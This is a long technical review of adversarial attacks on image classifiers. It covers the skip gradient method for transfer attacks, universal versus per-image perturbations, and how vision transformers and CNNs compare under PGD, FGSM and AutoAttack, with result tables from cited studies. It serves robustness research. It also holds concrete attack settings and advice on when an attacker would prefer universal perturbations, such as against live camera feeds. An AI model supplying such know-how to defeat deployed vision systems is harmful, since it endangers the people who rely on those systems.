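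For the main test of the idea, they computed ten-step PGD on eight surrogates, with and without SGM, and used the images against Inception v3. The budget was 16/255, the step size two gray levels, and γ was 0.5 throughout. They repeated each attack five times, and the standard deviations were all below one percentage point. The results for the five ResNets were:

| Surrogate | Residual blocks | PGD | PGD with SGM |
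|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.23% | 28.92% |
| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.38% | 43.43% |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.80% | 36.71% |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 22.98% | 38.38% |
| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.56% | 44.84% |

The other three surrogates were DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its group. DenseNet-201 gave the best result, 65.48% with SGM compared with 36.01% without it. DenseNets concatenate these outputs instead of adding them, so the formula with 1 + f′ describes them only loosely. The attacker can still shrink the gradient at each module.

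All the surrogates had classified the images correctly, but Inception v3 may have misclassified some of them even before the attack. Those errors could inflate every figure, though not the gain from SGM, since both versions of the attack used the same images.

Wu and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples transfer better when the surrogate has more skip connections, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that SGM helps. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 have the same number of blocks, yet SGM gained 19 points on one and 14 on the other. ResNet-34 also beat ResNet-101, which has twice as many blocks. The researchers limit the claim to networks with the same type of block. It holds there, but each group has only two or three networks, which also differ in depth. Against VGG19, the older attacks transferred worse from the deeper ResNets. The researchers suspect that a surrogate works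 best when its architecture resembles the target's.

The next table compares SGM with the earlier remedies, giving success rates at 16/255 for attacks computed on DenseNet-201. All the attacks except FGSM took ten steps. SENet-154 is a CNN with 154 layers.

| Attack | VGG19 | SENet-154 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.87% | 34.94% | 31.21% |
| PGD | 57.61% | 39.78% | 36.01% |
| Momentum | 75.09% | 64.38% | 59.62% |
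| Random transformations | 78.11% | 61.75% | 60.04% |
| PGD with SGM | 82.66% | 72.03% | 65.48% |
| Momentum and random transformations | 87.16% | 79.80% | 76.68% |
| All three | 93.00% | 89.86% | 85.72% |

SGM did better than either remedy alone but worse than the two combined. Adding it to that combination raised the success rate by 6 to 10 points, so it seems to contribute something the others don't. The attacks also differ in how much of the allowed change they use. With a cap of 16 gray levels, the root-mean-square change per pixel value was 6.29 for PGD, 7.71 for SGM and 12.55 for momentum. Some of momentum's advantage over PGD may therefore come from a larger total change, as Dong and colleagues themselves suggested. SGM achieved its higher success rates with a much smaller total change than momentum.

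Altering the gradient barely lowers the attack's success on the surrogate itself. Ten-step PGD with SGM still fooled ResNet-152 and DenseNet-201 on more than 99% of images when each served as both surrogate and target. In one-step attacks SGM helped, raising FGSM's success on ResNet-152 from 71.53% to 76.90%. The linear approximation of the loss is poor over a step of 16 gray levels, so an altered gradient can work better than the true one. SGM lost this advantage for steps below two gray levels.

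### How much depends on the settings

The choice of γ matters a lot. In the comparison with other attacks, Wu and colleagues used 0.5 for DenseNets but 0.2 for ResNets, and the smaller value raised the success rate of attacks made on ResNet-152 against Inception v3 from 44.84% to 57.22%. These values had worked best when they varied γ from 0.1 to 1.0, but they left the rival attacks at their published settings, which somewhat favours SGM. A real attacker could also tune γ by attacking another model they have, because the best value depended mainly on the surrogate and hardly on the target.

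*On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024), a longer study by an overlapping team, fixed γ at 0.6 and added SGM to 35 existing attacks. SGM helped in almost all cases. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, for example, it raised the momentum attack's success rate on SENet-154 from 45.45% to 57.10%.

Other changes to the backward pass can work better than SGM. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes a method that computes the gradient as if some of the ReLUs were absent. In a one-step attack on ImageNet at about 13/255, the paper reports an average success rate of 39.45% for this method and 33.05% for SGM.

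Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, tested SGM and more than 30 other methods in a common benchmark and criticized how researchers usually test such attacks. Many studies try a new method on few models and only on top of a basic attack such as BIM, so its gain might disappear once the attacker also uses better optimization. The tests of SGM with momentum and random transformations partly address this objection, but the original study targeted only CNNs and used a large perturbation budget. With a budget of 8/255, BIM computed on ResNet-50 left the benchmark's targets, which included transformers, with an average accuracy of 87.79%.

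Li and colleagues also found that many studies feed attacked images directly into the target model, although a deployed classifier usually resizes and crops images first. Without this preprocessing, the average accuracy was 86.16%, so omitting it overstated the attack's strength only slightly in this case.

### From convolutional blocks to transformer blocks

In a transformer block, Wang and colleagues apply the decay to both residual modules, self-attention (A) and the feed-forward network (M). The block computes z′ = z + A(z) and then z′ + M(z′). With separate decay factors for the two modules, the gradient through the block is multiplied by

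(1 + γ_M M′)(1 + γ_A A′) = 1 + γ_M M′ + γ_A A′ + γ_M γ_A M′A′.

The standard version uses the same γ for both modules of a block, so a path through both has the weight γ². In a ViT-B, the attacker applies the decay in 24 places.

To see which module matters more, the researchers attacked a ViT-B with every combination of the two factors on a grid from 0.1 to 1.0. Shrinking only the feed-forward gradient did not improve transfer. Moderately shrinking the attention gradient did, and shrinking both worked best. They suggest that attention picks up many model-specific features, so its gradient needs shrinking.

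Damping the gradient through attention too much made attacks transfer worse than plain PGD did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of useful information, which the architecture may explain. In a ViT with a class token, the gradient has to pass through attention to reach the pixels. No gradient would reach them if γ_A were zero, and if γ_A is very small, nearly all of the gradient that reaches them comes from paths that cross attention only once. A CNN doesn't have this problem, because its skip connections lead back towards the pixels.

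The same study extends SGM to networks that have no skip connections but have parallel branches of different lengths. An Inception v3 block, for instance, has branches with one, two or three convolutions. Multiplying the gradient by γ at each convolution gives these branches the weights γ, γ² and γ³. Applying γ only once, on the longest branch, brought almost no benefit.

### Why it might work

The same researchers also offer a theoretical explanation. Networks tend to do well on images that resemble their training data and badly on others, so a perturbation that moves an image away from the typical images of its class should harm many networks, whatever their architecture. The researchers measure how well the direction in which the attack pushes the image aligns with the direction that leads away from the data. Earlier work had found that better-aligned attacks transfer better.

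The theorem covers a model with two input numbers, two classes and a single residual block, ŷ = x + g(x). It assumes a hinge loss (which is zero once the score for the true class is high enough), a limit on how steep g can be, and certain inequalities between its second derivatives. Under these conditions, some γ between 0 and 1 makes the SGM gradient align at least as well as the ordinary gradient.

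The theorem falls far short of explaining the experiments. It does not identify which γ works or how large the improvement is, and "at least as well" means the improvement could be zero. It covers only one block, which has just two paths, so it does not account for the steeper discount on longer paths. The theorem is also about alignment, and the link between alignment and transfer comes from experiments on other attacks.

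The proof has two further problems. First, it shows that the ordinary gradient's alignment is negative or zero and that SGM's alignment approaches zero as γ does. A very small γ therefore always suffices, but in the experiments transfer got worse when γ became too small. Second, the last step takes γ from the union of the ranges that work for individual images, but a single value that works for all images would have to lie in the intersection of those ranges.

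Another possible explanation is that SGM reduces interactions between pixels. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) discusses SGM, momentum and other methods, and argues that almost all of them reduce these interactions, although their inventors proposed them for different reasons. This would explain why such different changes to an attack all improve transfer. It is less clear why adding SGM to momentum and random transformations still helps so much, unless each method reduces interactions that the others leave in place.

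## Why each perturbation is made for one image

SGM makes a perturbation less specific to the surrogate, but the attacker still has to compute a new one for every image. FGSM, PGD and SGM all use the gradient at a particular image, so a perturbation that makes a network label a panda as a gibbon may not change its label for a bus. Attackers can also find a single perturbation that fools a network on most images, but they do this by optimizing it over many images.

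### Two definitions

An attack is image-dependent if its perturbation is a function of the image and its label,

δ = A(x, y),

so that the attacker has to evaluate A again for each new image. For FGSM, A(x, y) is ε times the sign of the loss gradient at x. In PGD the random start matters too, so two runs on the same photograph give somewhat different perturbations. The function need not compute gradients at all. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a separate network, called a generator, that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it.

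A universal perturbation v is the same for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, introduced the idea. They require v to stay within a budget and to change the predicted class k(x) on most natural images:

k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for most x.

The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. Unlike the attack success rate, it does not depend on the true label, so an image also counts as fooled if the perturbation corrects a wrong prediction.

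Their algorithm starts with a perturbation v = 0 and goes through a set of images one by one. If adding v does not yet change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that does, adds it to v, and projects v back into the budget. After several passes over 10,000 training images, with a budget of 10/255, the perturbations changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, depending on which of six CNNs they attacked. The rates on the training images were at most two percentage points higher.

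Later methods are closer to PGD. They maximize the average loss over n images,

(1/n) · [J(θ, x₁ + v, y₁) + … + J(θ, xₙ + v, yₙ)],

by averaging the gradient over a batch of images before each step. An image-dependent attack could always reach the same average loss by using v on every image, so a perfect one can never do worse. Real attacks are not perfect. With similar generators and a budget of 10/255, Poursaeed and colleagues fooled Inception v3 on 98.3% of images with image-dependent perturbations and 82.7% with a universal one. On VGG16, an older CNN, the universal perturbation did slightly better, at 83.7% compared with 80.8%. The image-dependent generator could have output that same pattern every time, so its training evidently missed a better solution.

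### Where the dependence comes from

In a linear model with two classes, the perturbation depends on the image's label and on nothing else about it. In the logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on 3s and 7s, with the labels y = 1 and y = −1, the loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))), and its gradient with respect to x is a positive number times −y·w. The image affects only the positive number, which FGSM discards when it takes the sign:

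δ = −ε · y · sign(w).

Every 3 therefore gets the same perturbation, and every 7 gets the negative of that perturbation. Adding a 3's perturbation to a 7 would make the model more confident that the image is a 7.

With more than two classes, even a linear model gives different perturbations for images of the same class. If each class k has a weight vector wₖ and the model gives it the probability pₖ, the gradient of the cross-entropy is

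p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_Kw_K − w_y.

The probabilities change with the image, so the signs of the sum can change too. One 3 may look a little like an 8 and another a little like a 5, so the best attack pushes them towards different wrong answers.

In a nonlinear network, the same change to an input number can raise the score from one starting value and lower it from another. Suppose an attacker wants to lower the score |x|, which a network can compute with two ReLUs as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). At x = 0.5 the slope is 1, so a step of −0.1 lowers the score to 0.4. At x = −0.5 the slope is −1, so the same step moves the input to −0.6 and raises the score to 0.6. No single step lowers the score at both points. But for the inputs 0.5, 0.7 and −0.5, a step of −0.1 lowers the score in two of three cases, and a universal perturbation similarly relies on one change working for most images.

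Each image activates a different set of ReLUs in a CNN, and the gradient passes only through the active ones. In a vision transformer, the attention weights also change with the image, which changes how the gradient reaches each patch.

### How much carries over to other images

A perturbation depends only partly on the image it was made for. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that perturbations generalize across clean images because their direction matters more than the exact starting point. To a first approximation, a perturbation raises the loss on any image whose gradient has a positive dot product with it, so the same perturbation can work on two images with similar gradients.

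Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether a perturbation made for one image also works on others, using CaffeNet, an early CNN. They computed an FGSM perturbation for one randomly chosen image, scaled it to various L2 norms and added it to every image in the validation set. They did the same with other patterns. At a norm of 2,000, about five gray levels per pixel value, their universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of images and random noise on 10%. The perturbation made for one image did much worse than the universal one.

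A second experiment measured how much perturbations for different images have in common. The researchers computed the smallest successful perturbation for each of many images and extracted the 100 directions that best accounted for all of them. A random mixture of these directions, again with a norm of 2,000, fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of new images. In a linear two-class model, a single direction would account for all the perturbations, whereas unrelated perturbations would spread over all the roughly 150,000 dimensions. CaffeNet falls between these cases, so a perturbation made for one image can have some effect on others without being a good attack on them.

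In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of perturbation directly. They gave VGG19 an image alone, a perturbation alone, and the sum of the two, then correlated the class scores for the sum with those for each part. If the scores for the sum resemble those for the perturbation, the perturbation dominates. To check the method, they added two ordinary photographs together, for 1,000 pairs. In 445 cases the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of those cases that photograph's scores also had the higher correlation with the scores for the sum.

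Zhang, Benz and colleagues compared the scores a network gives to an image, to a perturbation, and to the sum of the two. When they used a universal perturbation aimed at the class "sea lion", the scores for the sum followed those for the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those for the image. An untargeted universal perturbation also dominated, though less strongly. With PGD perturbations, the image dominated instead, and the perturbation alone produced scores unlike those for the sum, yet the network misclassified the picture. The researchers conclude that universal perturbations contain features that the network recognizes on any background, while a PGD perturbation forms features only together with its own image.

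This fits the poor results of reusing a perturbation, but the main analysis uses only one photograph. The correlation also covers all 1,000 class scores, while an attack needs to change only the top few. A PGD perturbation might therefore have a recognizable effect that barely affects the correlation.

Some attacks fall between per-image and universal attacks. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) computes one perturbation per class, as FGSM effectively does for a linear two-class model. It reports fooling rates of 34% to 51% on ImageNet networks, compared with 8% to 10% for random perturbations.

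An attack can also compute a new perturbation for each image and still produce perturbations that are almost universal. In *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*, Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) trained a surrogate on several datasets so that attacks on it would work elsewhere. They used its gradient to compute a perturbation for each image, but the perturbations all looked alike and consisted mainly of one sine wave in each color channel. A perturbation made for one image also worked on others, even from different datasets. Optimizing the three waves directly, without this surrogate, worked about as well.

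### Specific to an image or specific to a model

Whether a perturbation works on other images is a separate question from whether it works on other models. The word "universal" can blur the two, and the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) points out that it refers to images, not models. An experimenter can test them separately by keeping the same perturbation and changing only the image or only the model.

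A perturbation can be universal across images and still work on only one model. The "sea lion" perturbation that Zhang, Benz and colleagues computed on VGG16 made that network classify 82.9% of images as sea lions, but it made a 152-layer ResNet do so for only 0.01%. Counting any wrong answer, the rate on the ResNet was 36.7%. An SGM perturbation is made for one image but can fool several CNNs on that image.

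When an attack computed on a ResNet fails on an unseen transformer, the failure is due to the change of model, since the image is the same. Running the same attack again on that image would not help.

Some universal perturbations transfer reasonably well to other models. One that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed on VGG-19 fooled that network on 77.8% of images and five other CNNs on 53.6% to 73.5%. Optimizing over many images may discourage patterns that depend on irregularities around a single image, but it does not directly remove quirks that the surrogate shows on every image.

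### Universal perturbations against transformers

Benz and colleagues computed universal perturbations at 10/255 on ViTs, ResNets and MLP-Mixers. An MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches like a ViT but uses small feed-forward networks instead of attention to combine them. The table gives attack success rates for five of their models on the set of 1,000 images. Its first row gives the share of errors before any attack.

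| Perturbation computed on | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Mixer-B/16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.3% | 10.7% | 13.8% | 16.3% | 7.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 93.9% | 32.7% | 95.7% | 46.4% | 37.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 42.1% | 84.8% | 95.6% | 41.6% | 31.7% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 16.6% | 14.9% | 98.6% | 43.3% | 30.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 13.5% | 11.6% | 95.7% | 93.7% | 63.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 12.0% | 95.4% | 63.4% | 91.9% |

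When the attacker has the target's gradients, the ViTs have no clear advantage. ViT-L resisted best, but ViT-B did no better than the ResNets. Using one pattern for all images also weakens the attack. Image-dependent PGD fooled ViT-L on every image with less than a third of the perturbation budget.

Universal perturbations from the ResNets hardly affected the ViTs. Their success rates were only 11.6% to 13.5%, and most of those errors existed before the attack, assuming the rates count existing errors as they do elsewhere in the study. ResNet-50's perturbation raised ViT-B's error rate by about three percentage points, while ViT-B's raised ResNet-50's by thirty. From these results, an attacker has no reason to expect a universal perturbation from a CNN to succeed on a transformer where an image-dependent one fails.

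Universal perturbations had success rates above 95% against Mixer-B, whichever model they came from. Image-dependent attacks from the ResNets fooled it on less than 30% of images, despite their larger budget of 16/255. Mixer-B also coped better than ResNet-50 with ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and snow. Benz and colleagues say they have no clear explanation for the high rates. Mixers may have a real weakness to repeated patch patterns, but rates this uniform could also come from a mistake in the evaluation, such as wrongly scaled inputs. Random noise of the same size would have been a useful control.

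Newer work does not fit neatly into the two families either. In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024), Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets used white-box access to each model to compute universal perturbations from only 256 images. One method changed all pixels by up to 10/255, and another changed 5% of the pixels by up to the full range of values.

| Model | Kind | All pixels, 10/255 | 5% of pixels, large changes |
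|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 50.1% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 35.9% | 94.8% |
| Inception v3 | CNN | 27.9% | 85.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | CNN | 34.4% | 37.1% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | CNN | 13.5% | 15.2% |
| DeiT base | Transformer | 31.1% | 43.4% |
| ViT base | Transformer | 26.0% | 52.5% |

These are fooling rates, so they are not directly comparable with the results of Benz and colleagues. The transformers resisted the sparse attack much better than the ResNets did, but the two EfficientNets, which are CNNs, resisted it better still. On the ViT, the sparse perturbation formed a rough grid along the borders between patches.

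In *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) slightly change the surrogate's weights during the attack, so that the perturbation has to work on many variants of the model. At 10/255, a perturbation computed this way on a ViT-B fooled five CNNs on an average of 54.6% of images, compared with 40.5% for a basic universal method. The new method fooled ResNet-152, the most resistant of the five, on 38.3% of images. This experiment used transformers only as surrogates, so it provides little evidence of how well they resist universal perturbations computed on CNNs.

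### Cost, access and the attacker's choice

An image-dependent attack computes new gradients for each image, so twenty-step PGD computes a million gradients for 50,000 images. A universal attack that makes 20 passes over 10,000 images computes 200,000 gradients, as many as PGD needs for 10,000 images, but it can then perturb any further image by adding the same perturbation. On VGG16, Zhang, Xu and colleagues needed 2 hours and 21 minutes to compute a universal perturbation with their method and 28 minutes with the basic method.

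A trained generator can also produce image-dependent attacks quickly. The one that Poursaeed and colleagues trained against Inception v3 took 0.28 milliseconds per image, whereas a strong iterative attack they cite took several minutes. But the attacker must still run each image through the generator before the classifier receives it, which for a live camera means intercepting every frame. An attacker with a universal perturbation can add it to images they have never seen.

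Computing the universal perturbation usually requires other images, but sometimes only a few. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) reports a fooling rate of 56% using only 16 images. The number needed depends heavily on the method. When the number of images was reduced from 10,000 to 500, the basic method's fooling rate on ResNet-152 fell from 90.3% to 18.9%, while the rate for the method of Zhang, Xu and colleagues fell only from 92.9% to 83.9%.

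The images can come from outside the target's training data. Zhang, Benz and colleagues used photographs from COCO, a dataset for object detection, and still fooled VGG16 on 92.2% of ImageNet images. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) describes an attack that uses no training images and tests it on nine CNNs.

Defenders can train a network against a fixed pattern, but the benefit can be small. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CNN further on images altered with ten universal perturbations, then computed a new perturbation for the updated network. The fooling rate fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, but rose to 80.0% after a second round.

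An attacker would prefer a universal perturbation for a large or continuous stream of images, or when they cannot see the images in advance. An image-dependent attack is better for a few known images and a tight budget. It also suits researchers measuring robust accuracy.

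## Direct attacks on released models

The claim that vision transformers resist adversarial attacks better than CNNs goes back to a few 2021 and 2022 white-box studies of released models. Those studies disagreed, and *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) still describes two camps, one holding that transformers are more robust and the other that they are just as vulnerable. Besides the very different perturbation budgets, the choice of CNNs for comparison explains much of the disagreement.

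### Four studies on one scale

Shao and colleagues ran 40 steps of PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images at four budgets, all below three gray levels. Benz and colleagues ran 20 steps, Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran eight, and Mahmood and colleagues tried six attacks at 16/255. The table gives robust accuracy for one transformer and one CNN from each study, ordered by budget. Benz and colleagues instead reported attack success rates over all images, so subtracting those rates from 100% gives the robust accuracy. Their success rates at 0.3/255 were 63.6% for ViT-B/16 and 86.3% for ResNet-50. At 1/255, they were 97.5% and 99.5%.

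| Budget | Study and attack | Transformer | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26/255 | Shao and colleagues, PGD | ViT-S/16: 55.4% | ResNeXt-50: 28.2% |
| 0.26/255 | Shao and colleagues, AutoAttack | ViT-S/16: 48.1% | ResNeXt-50: 13.2% |
| 0.3/255 | Benz and colleagues, PGD | ViT-B/16: 36.4% | ResNet-50: 13.7% |
| 0.77/255 | Shao and colleagues, PGD | ViT-S/16: 24.6% | ResNeXt-50: 3.2% |
| 0.77/255 | Shao and colleagues, AutoAttack | ViT-S/16: 6.0% | ResNeXt-50: 0.2% |
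| 1/255 | Benz and colleagues, PGD | ViT-B/16: 2.5% | ResNet-50: 0.5% |
| 1/255 | Bhojanapalli and colleagues, PGD, models trained on ImageNet only | ViT-B/16: 14.3% | ResNet-101: 2.0% |
| 1/255 | Bhojanapalli and colleagues, PGD, models pretrained on 300 million images | ViT-B/16: 5.4% | ResNet-101: 8.1% |
| 2.55/255 | Shao and colleagues, PGD | ViT-S/16: 1.0% | ResNeXt-50: 0.4% |
| 16/255 | Mahmood and colleagues, PGD | ViT-B/16: 0.0% | ResNet-50: 0.0% |

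ResNeXt-50 is a variant of ResNet-50 that splits its convolutions into groups. Before any attack, it and ViT-S/16 both classified 77.6% of ImageNet images correctly, so a difference in ordinary accuracy does not explain the 27-point gap at the smallest budget. Mahmood and colleagues tested seven ImageNet models. At 16/255, PGD and three of their other attacks each fooled every model on every image. They concluded that transformers provide no additional security against an attacker with full access to the model.

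The gap in accuracy between two models has to close as both approach zero, so it also helps to compare the budgets an attacker needs. Benz and colleagues found that PGD fooled ResNet-50 on 86.3% of images at 0.3/255 and ViT-B/16 on 86.5% at 0.5/255. In Shao and colleagues' tests, PGD left ResNeXt-50 with 28.2% accuracy at 0.26/255 and ViT-S/16 with 24.6% at 0.77/255. On these figures, an attacker needs between one and a half and three times the budget for a transformer. That is a real difference in sensitivity, but an attacker who may change each pixel value by 16 gray levels has far more budget than either kind of model requires.

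Benz and colleagues also ran two attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, by L2 norm, that fools the model. One of them, the Carlini-Wagner attack, needed a norm of 0.468 to fool ViT-B/16, about a quarter more than the 0.371 it needed for ResNet-50. It needed 0.335 for a ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet, less than for ResNet-50.

The advantage at small budgets holds across nearly all classes. Benz and colleagues attacked all 50,000 validation images at 0.3/255 and compared the models class by class. The ViTs and MLP-Mixers were each more robust than the CNNs on more than 945 of the 1,000 classes, though robustness varied widely between classes. ViT-L/16, for example, classified every attacked "yellow lady's slipper" image correctly and every attacked "screen" image incorrectly.

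The vision transformers' advantage may be limited to attacks that change pixel values, though. When Shao and colleagues used an attack that slightly warps the image instead, ViT-S/16 kept 12.4% accuracy and four CNNs kept between 10.8% and 11.8%. They considered this consistent with their other results, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### How pretraining changes the ranking

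Bhojanapalli and colleagues at Google tested ViTs and ResNets pretrained on the same three datasets: ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, and JFT-300M, which has about 300 million images. All the models were then trained further on ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD at one gray level, with the ViT first in each cell. In the ResNet names, "x3" means the layers are three times as wide as usual.

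| Pair | ImageNet only | ImageNet-21k | JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101x1 | 14.3%, 2.0% | 10.3%, 10.5% | 5.4%, 8.1% |
| ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50x3 | 17.2%, 4.8% | 15.9%, 13.0% | 9.5%, 13.4% |
| ViT-L/16 and ResNet-101x3 | 13.0%, 7.3% | 16.2%, 14.4% | 19.7%, 19.5% |
| ViT-L/32 and ResNet-152x4 | 16.0%, 10.5% | 24.7%, 13.9% | 17.6%, 17.9% |

The ViTs are more robust than the ResNets in every pair when the models are trained only on ImageNet. With pretraining on JFT-300M, the ResNets are more robust in the two pairs with smaller ViTs, and the other two pairs are nearly tied. Bhojanapalli and colleagues write that pretraining on larger datasets improves robustness to these attacks. All four ResNets were more robust with either larger dataset than with ImageNet alone, but the two Base ViTs became less robust each time the dataset grew.

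These results make it harder to interpret the comparison by Benz and colleagues at the same budget, because their ViT-B/16 was pretrained on ImageNet-21k and their ResNet-50 was not. When both models had that pretraining, ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101x1 were about equally robust. Extra data did not help every CNN. Benz and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-50 pretrained on 940 million images with hashtags, and at 0.3/255 PGD fooled it slightly more often than the ResNet-50 without this pretraining (90.2% against 86.3%). Shao and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with the same pretraining and a similar CNN pretrained on 100 million images, and neither was more robust than the CNNs trained on ImageNet alone. They concluded that pretraining on clean images does not improve robustness. The kind of pretraining may matter more than the amount, but none of these studies varied the two separately.

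The absolute accuracies in the pretraining table are probably too high. The attack took eight steps of an eighth of a gray level, which add up to exactly its budget of one gray level, so it could change a pixel value by the full budget only if the gradient's sign there never changed. At the same budget, the 20-step attack by Benz and colleagues left ViT-B/16 with 2.5% accuracy, compared with 10.3% in the table for a ViT-B/16 with similar pretraining. The images and their resolution also differed, so the attack may not explain the whole gap.

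### Why FGSM alone misleads

The ranking at one gray level also depends on the attack. Among the models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the ViT did better in three of the four pairs under PGD, but the ResNet did better in all four under FGSM. Among those pretrained on JFT-300M, the ResNet also did better in all four under FGSM, by as much as 14 points. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suspect that FGSM produces a pattern coordinated over a larger area on the ViT because the model's first layer maps a whole patch at once. PGD can build up such a pattern over several steps on either kind of model.

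FGSM results are most misleading at large budgets. Mahmood and colleagues attacked several CNNs, including BiT-M-R152x4, a 152-layer ResNet with very wide layers and pretraining on ImageNet-21k. At 16/255, it looked by far the most robust model under FGSM, with 60.9% accuracy compared with 29.8% for the best transformer, but its accuracy under PGD was 0.0%.

In the experiments of Benz and colleagues, FGSM produced the opposite error, making the transformer look more robust than the ResNet. At 3/255, FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 93.9% of images and ViT-L/16 on only 67.3%, while PGD fooled both on every image. FGSM therefore doesn't consistently make one family look more robust. Its result depends on how quickly the gradient changes along a single long step, which varies from model to model.

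### Masked gradients and AutoAttack

PGD can fail for a related reason, gradient masking, in which a model's gradient gives an attacker little useful information even though adversarial examples exist within the budget. High accuracy under attack then reflects PGD's failure to find those examples.

A model can mask its gradient by being very confident. If the true class leads its closest rival by 2 in the score and all other classes are far behind, the softmax gives the rival a probability of about 0.12. The gradient of the cross-entropy is proportional to that probability. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but the lead becomes 200 and the rival's probability falls to about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient and its sign are also zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. The model then looks robust,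 although an attacker could easily defeat it by first dividing the scores by 100.

Mahmood and colleagues checked whether self-attention might mask gradients by including BPDA, an attack that replaces troublesome parts of the network with smooth approximations during the backward pass. BPDA was weaker than plain PGD, leaving the ImageNet transformers with 7.3% to 8.4% accuracy. Using only the ordinary gradients, PGD reduced their accuracy to 0% at 16/255.

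At small budgets the question is harder to settle, since some images survive, possibly only because the attack is weak. AutoAttack guards against this by combining four attacks that fail for different reasons. Two are PGD variants, one of which uses the cross-entropy loss. The other's loss is based on the difference between the true class's score and the highest other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the trick above doesn't work against it. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error.

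AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) chose its ImageNet models from a public leaderboard that ranks them by accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

Shao and colleagues also checked whether their PGD had run long enough by plotting the loss against the number of steps for ViT-S/16 and ResNet-18. The ViT's loss leveled off at a much lower value, and they concluded that its better result was not due to insufficient optimization. The plot does rule out the possibility that PGD just needed more steps on the ViT. But PGD can level off far below the highest loss possible within the perturbation limit, and their AutoAttack results suggest that it did. At a limit of 0.77/255, ViT-S/16 kept 24.6% accuracy under PGD but only 6.0% under AutoAttack, so about three quarters of the images that withstood PGD had adversarial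 examples within the same limit.

At a budget of 0.26/255, all four sizes of Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, did better than ResNeXt-50 under PGD but worse under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. They kept 33.5% to 40.0% under PGD, against 28.2% for ResNeXt-50, and 2.4% to 7.9% under AutoAttack, against 13.2%. The plain ViTs kept 39.8% to 48.1% under AutoAttack, while no CNN kept more than 21.6%. At this budget, there is therefore good evidence that the original ViT design is more robust than CNNs, but not that all vision transformers are.

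Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, tested only images that all their models classified correctly, so existing errors did not affect the results. They concluded that transformers are generally more robust, but the best model changed with the attack. Under PGD at 1/255, ViT-S/16 did best, while the ResNets matched ViT-L/16 and beat ViT-B/16. This PGD attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so it had the same difficulty reaching the limit of the budget as the eight-step attack of Bhojanapalli and colleagues. ViT-S/16 also did best under AutoAttack. Under FGSM, hybrids that add local processing to a transformer did best, and the ResNet beat both ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16.

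### Attacks that use no gradients of the target

Benz and colleagues tried two attacks that ignore gradients, each on 100 images. If transformers only seemed robust because their gradients mislead attackers, these attacks should work equally well on transformers and convolutional networks. One of them, the Boundary Attack, uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping it misclassified. Its final perturbations had an L2 norm of 1.740 for ResNet-50, 3.980 for ViT-B/16 and 7.408 for ViT-L/16.

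The transformers' advantage appears much larger under the Boundary Attack than under the white-box attacks, mainly, it seems, because the Boundary Attack searches less efficiently on transformers, and not because adversarial examples are that much farther away. The norms it finds are only upper limits on the smallest perturbation that works. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses gradients, fooled ViT-L/16 with a norm of 0.459, about a sixteenth of what the Boundary Attack needed. For ResNet-50 the ratio was about one to five. An attacker limited to the kind of queries the Boundary Attack uses would still face the extra difficulty.

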